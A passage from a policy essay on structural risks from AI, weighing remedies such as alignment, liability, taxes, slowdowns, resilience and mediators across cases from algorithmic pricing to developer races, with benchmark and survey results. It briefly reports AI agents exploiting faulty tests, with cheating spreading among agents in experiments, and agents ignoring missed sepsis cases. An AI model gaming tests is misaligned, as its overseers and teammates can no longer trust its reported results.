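Several AI developers are asking for agreements between competitors, which regulators fear in pricing. A legislature could exempt safety agreements from competition law, but companies would then have a reason to describe ordinary cartels as safety agreements. The American engineers who banned competitive bidding, for example, said they were protecting the public. It would be safer to exempt only limits that a public body had written or approved, though that body would need enough technical staff to tell real safety measures from those that merely suit the companies.

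Openness strengthens any agreement whose members might cheat, even one that harms the public. Two sellers can more easily keep prices high if each can see the other's price cuts, and two developers could more easily keep a promise not to start unsafe training runs if each could see the other's runs. Between nuclear powers, the effect of openness depends on what each side can see. Counting a rival's missiles can reassure both sides, but locating them gives the rival a reason to fear a first strike.

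Showing the information to an inspector instead of to rivals would remove part of this conflict. But in the RealPage case, landlords could benefit from each other's private data without seeing it, because the software turned the data into advice. An inspector of AI developers should therefore report breaches and stay out of decisions about what to build or when to release it.

More competition tends to lower prices, as it eventually did among the pricing agents, but in the model of the race between developers, extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. A government could in principle want many grocers but few AI companies. With few AI companies, however, employers would have fewer kinds of model to choose from, and the companies' owners would have more power over everybody else.

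Common standards help AI agents work together, but can also make them fail at the same time. Suppose the ordering agents of ten companies each misread one message in 20, independently of the others. The companies then adopt a common message format and a common model to interpret it, and each agent misreads only one message in 50, less than half as many as before. But if all ten agents now misread the same messages, the chance that they all misread a given message rises from about one in ten trillion to one in 50. That change is worthwhile for lunch orders but may be terrible for orders to sell shares. Regulators could avoid some of the problem by standardising how agents identify themselves and exchange messages, while letting companies use different models to make decisions.

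### Five candidates for a general remedy

Five measures are broad enough to be worth checking against all seven cases. The verdicts in this table rest mostly on reasoning, because hardly anyone has tried these measures for this purpose.

| | Aligning every system | Liability or taxes | Slower AI development | Social resilience | AI bargaining tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing agents | Could worsen | Helps a little | Misses | Could worsen | Could do either |
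| Trading programs | Misses | Could worsen | Misses | Helps | Misses |
| Hiring models | Misses | Could do either | Helps a little | Helps | Misses |
| Teams of AI agents | Helps | Helps | Misses | Helps | Helps |
| AI developers | Helps | Helps a little | Could do either | Misses | Misses |
| Nuclear-armed states | Could worsen | Misses | Helps a little | Could worsen | Misses |
| Loss of human influence | Could worsen | Could do either | Helps | Helps | Helps |

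If every AI system did what its developer intended, the race between developers would lose its worst danger, a disaster caused by the winner's AI. Teams of agents would also improve, because a model that reports a faulty test instead of exploiting it gives its teammates no cheat to copy. But the race is one reason developers might not manage to build such systems.

In most of the other cases, the systems already do what their owners want. A more faithful pricing agent would keep prices high more reliably, and a more accurate image-recognition program would find more missile launchers. Companies would also hand work over to AI sooner if they trusted it more, which would speed up the loss of human influence. Models can all wrongly reject the same applicant while following their owners' instructions.

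Hammond and colleagues think that aligning each agent is not enough, because agents that faithfully serve different people can still come into conflict. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind hold a compatible view. They see alignment as a way to implement solutions that people have chosen by other means. For example, if a legislature banned pricing agents from punishing a rival's price cut, companies would need agents that could follow such a vague rule. Alignment would make several other remedies easier to enforce, but people would still have to choose those remedies.

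### Making someone pay for the harm

Liability and taxes both make whoever causes a harm pay for it. They suit companies whose own teams of agents do damage, because it is clear which company should pay. They would not work between nuclear powers, because nobody could make those states pay.

Liability is hard to apply to structural risks. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct, which is the legal form of the counterfactual test. If it would have happened anyway, the defendant normally isn't liable. Under this usual rule, no actor is liable for a structural risk, because the harm would have happened even if any one of them had acted differently.

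Courts sometimes relax the rule. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had been harmed by a drug their mothers took in pregnancy but couldn't show which company had made the pills. California's supreme court let them claim damages from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. This approach requires a known product, a proven injury and defendants with money. It might work against vendors of hiring software if applicants could prove the injury. It would be of little use after a catastrophe that cost more than any AI developer was worth.

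A tax doesn't require proof of who harmed whom, but someone has to set the rate. In the example of ten funds that sell as the price falls, a $1 drop grows to $5 with ten funds and to $3.57 with nine, so removing any one fund would reduce the fall by $1.43. Charging each of the ten funds $1.43 would raise $14.30, nearly three times the whole fall. Dividing the extra $4 equally would charge each fund only 40 cents, and a fund might then keep the program even though its decision adds $1.43 to the fall. A treasury can collect more than the total harm, which a court awarding compensation usually can't do.

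Charges can also backfire. A tax on trading drives away buyers as well as sellers, and a lack of buyers helped turn one large sale into the crash of 2010. Employers who fear lawsuits may all pick the best-known screening vendor because that choice is easiest to defend, which would make their errors more alike. Taxing AI could pay for public services or give citizens a share of its ownership. But in the invented country where AI halved wages, capital already supplied 85% of public revenue, and taxing capital more would make the government depend even more on the owners of AI.

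### Slowing AI development

A slowdown would act directly on the race between developers and give legislatures more time to deal with the loss of human influence. If it covered military programs, it might also delay software that finds hidden weapons. More capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, so slower progress could help job applicants a little. But it would do nothing about harms that existing software can cause. The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules, and the German petrol stations raised their margins with software older than today's language models.

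Slowing down could also make the race worse later, because a ceiling on capability holds the leader back while others catch up. In the race model, when teams know each other's strength, a leader with a narrow lead has to cut safety much more to stay ahead than one with a wide lead. If governments lifted the ceiling before safety methods had improved, developers would resume the race from nearly equal positions.

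### Absorbing the harm or bargaining it away

Social resilience is a society's ability to absorb a harm and recover from it. Investors with savings can wait out a crash, generous unemployment pay helps people whom every employer rejects, and a company that can reverse its agents' actions loses less when they go wrong. Building resilience doesn't require anyone to predict which harm will come first. But a society cannot recover from human extinction, and one nuclear power's resilience can provoke another, as missile defences do. Compensation can also lead to more of the same harm. If a government gave every tenant $25 a month to cover the effect of joint pricing, landlords could raise rents again because tenants could now afford it.

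The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could bargain away many externalities if bargaining took no money or effort. In practice it takes a lot. If 10,000 tenants each overpay by $25 a month, they lose $250,000 a month in total, but $25 is hardly worth an evening of any one tenant's time. AI representatives might change that if they could find the other tenants and negotiate for a few cents per tenant, although some tenants would stay out and rely on the others to make threats. Agents that share a computing budget could similarly trade places in the queue.

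The same tools would make it easier to organise a cartel, so they could help landlords as much as tenants. They would do little for AI developers or nuclear powers, who can already talk to each other but lack a way to check what the other side says. An employer would also have little reason to bargain with an applicant its software ranks 90th.

### Why different problems may need different remedies

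In 1952, the economist Jan Tinbergen set out the rule that a government with several independent targets needs at least as many independent policy instruments. This explains why a general remedy is so hard to find. Suppose a government wants a safe race and varied hiring models but can control only the number of AI companies. With two companies, the race model gives no risk of disaster if losing the race is half as bad as a disaster. But if each company's hiring model independently misjudges a suitable applicant one time in five, both will reject her 4% of the time. With five companies, all of them would reject her only about once in 3,000 cases, but the risk of disaster rises to 60%.

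The government cannot meet both targets by changing only the number of companies. If it can also inspect companies and fine the careless ones, it can have five careful companies, which meets both. Tinbergen's rule counts against any proposal to fix all seven risks by adjusting one variable, but it does not imply that they need seven remedies, because risks that rise and fall together count as one target.

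Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation water, warned in 2007 against panaceas, by which she meant recommending one form of ownership or government for every shared resource. Private ownership, state control and management by the local community had each worked in some places and failed in others. Real herders often make rules together, unlike those in the well-known story who ruin their common pasture. Ostrom wanted researchers to ask the same questions about each case, such as how large the resource is, who uses it and what rules they already have, before suggesting a remedy. Trading halts support her point. The United States and China both used them, with different thresholds, and in China they seem to have hastened the selling.

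In 1973, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two professors of planning, called social problems such as crime "wicked", unlike chess problems, which have clear rules and recognisable solutions. People can't agree on how to state a wicked problem or when it is solved. Each one is essentially unique, and every attempt to solve it has consequences that nobody can undo.

Rittel and Webber's argument fits the gradual loss of human influence well, where researchers still disagree about what would count as evidence, but it fits the faster cases badly. Vaid could run 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among agents, changing one sentence at a time and starting again with fresh agents whenever something went wrong. The argument is therefore strongest for harms that are slow or irreversible, and it gives regulators little reason to treat every team of AI agents as a new problem.

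### Many risks, few games

Risks that look unrelated may have the same structure, so one remedy might work for all of them. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *GT-HARMBENCH* with 1,612 entries from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that other researchers have described. A language model, GPT-5.1, picked out 604 entries that involved real strategic interaction between several parties and matched them to six simple two-player games. It then wrote a scenario for each match, and 1,535 scenarios passed a check for realism and for fitting the game.

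Fifteen language models played these scenarios, each against a copy of itself. The last column of the table gives the average share of cases in which they reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff.

| Game | The players' problem | Typical AI risk | Scenarios | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each gains by defecting, whatever the other does | A race for capability | 490 | 47% |
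| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, and it is a disaster if neither does | Brinkmanship | 379 | 77% |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperation pays best, but only if both cooperate | Adopting safe practices | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | Both must make the same choice | Setting a standard | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to match, but they prefer different options | Choosing between rival standards | 141 | 47% |
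| No Conflict | The same choice suits both | None (a check on the test) | 28 | 100% |

Cobben and colleagues then gave six of the models extra text describing an arrangement between the players. The players could exchange messages, sign a binding contract, accept penalties for breaking one, pay each other, or follow a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each of them. All five helped on average. Contracts raised the share of best outcomes by 3 percentage points, while the mediator raised it by 31, from 62% to 93%.

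This is the best evidence so far for a shared remedy, but it has serious limits. The mediator existed only as a paragraph in a prompt, whereas two real governments would first have to find one they both trusted. The games also have two players and one round, unlike a job market with thousands of employers or a change that takes decades.

The averages also obscure what happened in Chicken, where contracts raised the rate of mutual disaster from 6% to 38% and messages raised it to 26%. A driver who is sure that the other will swerve does best by driving straight on, and if both are sure, they crash. Since each risk fitted about three of the games on average, a regulator often couldn't tell from the description of a risk whether a contract would help or make disaster more likely. Someone therefore has to diagnose the case before choosing a remedy, as Ostrom recommended.

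The score is also limited because it counts only the two players' payoffs. By that measure, two sellers who both charge $25 have reached the best outcome. The remedy with the best score is a trusted third party that collects information and privately recommends an action to each player. The government accused RealPage of doing much the same for competitors, so in the pricing case this remedy would itself be the offence.

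The results for individual models also bear on alignment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best joint outcome 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%, so how developers train a model clearly matters. But if those two played each other and chose as they had before, Claude's user would nearly always get the worst result. When different models played each other, scores fell by 6 points on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. A company that wants an agent for competitive work may well prefer a less cooperative one.

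### What every working rule seems to need

Zwetsloot and Dafoe set four conditions for collective rules: a shared definition, agreed lines, monitoring and punishment. These conditions apply to every risk, even if the rules differ, so they work as a checklist.

American trading halts meet all four conditions. Everyone can see a 7% fall, and the exchanges enforce the pause themselves. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite as a success, also met the conditions well. It named the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, set dates for reducing them, made countries report their production, and restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside. AI developers have a rough definition of their problem and partial means of monitoring, but no agreed limit and no punishment. Governments that want to stop the loss of human influence would have trouble even defining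 the problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that a rule may fail even if it meets all four conditions. Their other example, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, lasted only until one side left it.

### A few families of remedy

No single measure works in all seven cases, but a few methods recur. One is to impose a delay without requiring proof of fault. Examples include trading halts, a waiting period before developers use a new model for research, a checkout that stays blocked until an agent has read its messages, and storing warheads away from their missiles.

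Adding variety helps when the problem is everyone doing the same thing at once. Employers can hold separate lotteries for borderline applicants, and advice services can give savers different thresholds for selling. Fines, taxes and rules about which seller a marketplace displays first suit cases where actors profit from the harm, because they change what those actors gain.

Collecting information across actors comes closest to being useful in all seven cases. A financial regulator could find out how many funds would sell at once. Fictitious applications would show who gets rejected everywhere, a shared running total would show when several agents' payments add up to too much, and resident evaluators could compare developers. States can count one another's missile interceptors, and statistics offices could track how much public revenue comes from wages. But information alone changes nobody's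 incentives, so it must be combined with one of the other methods.

These families would spare regulators from starting from scratch each time, but regulators would still have to do most of the design work. For example, the safeguard that stopped the fall in May 2010 lasted five seconds, while Anthropic's waiting period lasts 14 days, and neither length would make sense in the other case. Google DeepMind's phrase "a bespoke approach" is accurate for this design work, but too pessimistic if it means that nothing carries over from one risk to the next.

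### Who is acting

Experts think moderate effort would achieve a good deal. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, the panel estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The panel included risk managers from financial companies and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

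| Risk | No new measures | With "pragmatic" measures |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |

For risks from interacting AI agents, the estimate with pragmatic measures was between 5% and 10%. The survey described those measures in one sentence, so each expert may have imagined a different policy. People who study AI risk may also worry about it more than others do. Still, the panel evidently thought that governments and companies could reduce the danger of a race more easily than the danger of concentrated power. One expert wrote that power is hard to spread by technical means because the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to benefit from it.

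The panel gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It thought users and the public were the most exposed. According to the accompanying analysis, safeguards on a model cannot fix market structure or the distribution of income, and when many parties share responsibility, it can end up with none of them. This is much like what happened when agents ignored missed sepsis cases because the problem belonged to a colleague.

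Large companies have said almost nothing in public about these risks. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) read 539 documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They recorded which of the same 24 risks each company acknowledged. Among the 100 largest, 32 mentioned none. Discrimination was the most commonly mentioned risk, acknowledged by 41 companies. It is relevant to the hiring case, but doesn't cover the problem of every employer making the same mistake. One company mentioned risks from interacting agents. None of the 100 largest mentioned racing or the concentration of power.

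The gap is widest for interacting agents. Experts held companies that deploy AI more responsible for this risk than for any of the other 23, with an average score of 4.7 out of 5. Companies may be acting on risks they don't mention, and most of the documents date from 2025 or earlier. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed and have said more about racing than almost anyone.

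Saeri and colleagues propose that every large company report on a short common list of risks, plus others relevant to its industry and role. Companies that deploy AI would have to cover the risks from interacting agents. There is some evidence that reporting changes behaviour. After Britain made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European companies. However, emissions are easier to report than structural risks because each company can measure its own. A bank can describe its trading agents in full and still not know whether they would sell at the same moment as everyone else's, so a regulator would have to combine the reports.

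Researchers have shown more interest than companies. *Expert Survey* (2025) scored possible research projects by importance and tractability, and work on interactions between agents consistently ranked high. There is less agreement on who should apply the results. One member of the Delphi panel wanted the firms that carry traffic between agents to require authentication for every sensitive request, which would work even where no single company controls all the agents. Other members doubted that infrastructure firms should bear this responsibility. The disagreement depends on how far back along the supply chain people think responsibility should reach, so more data would not settle it.
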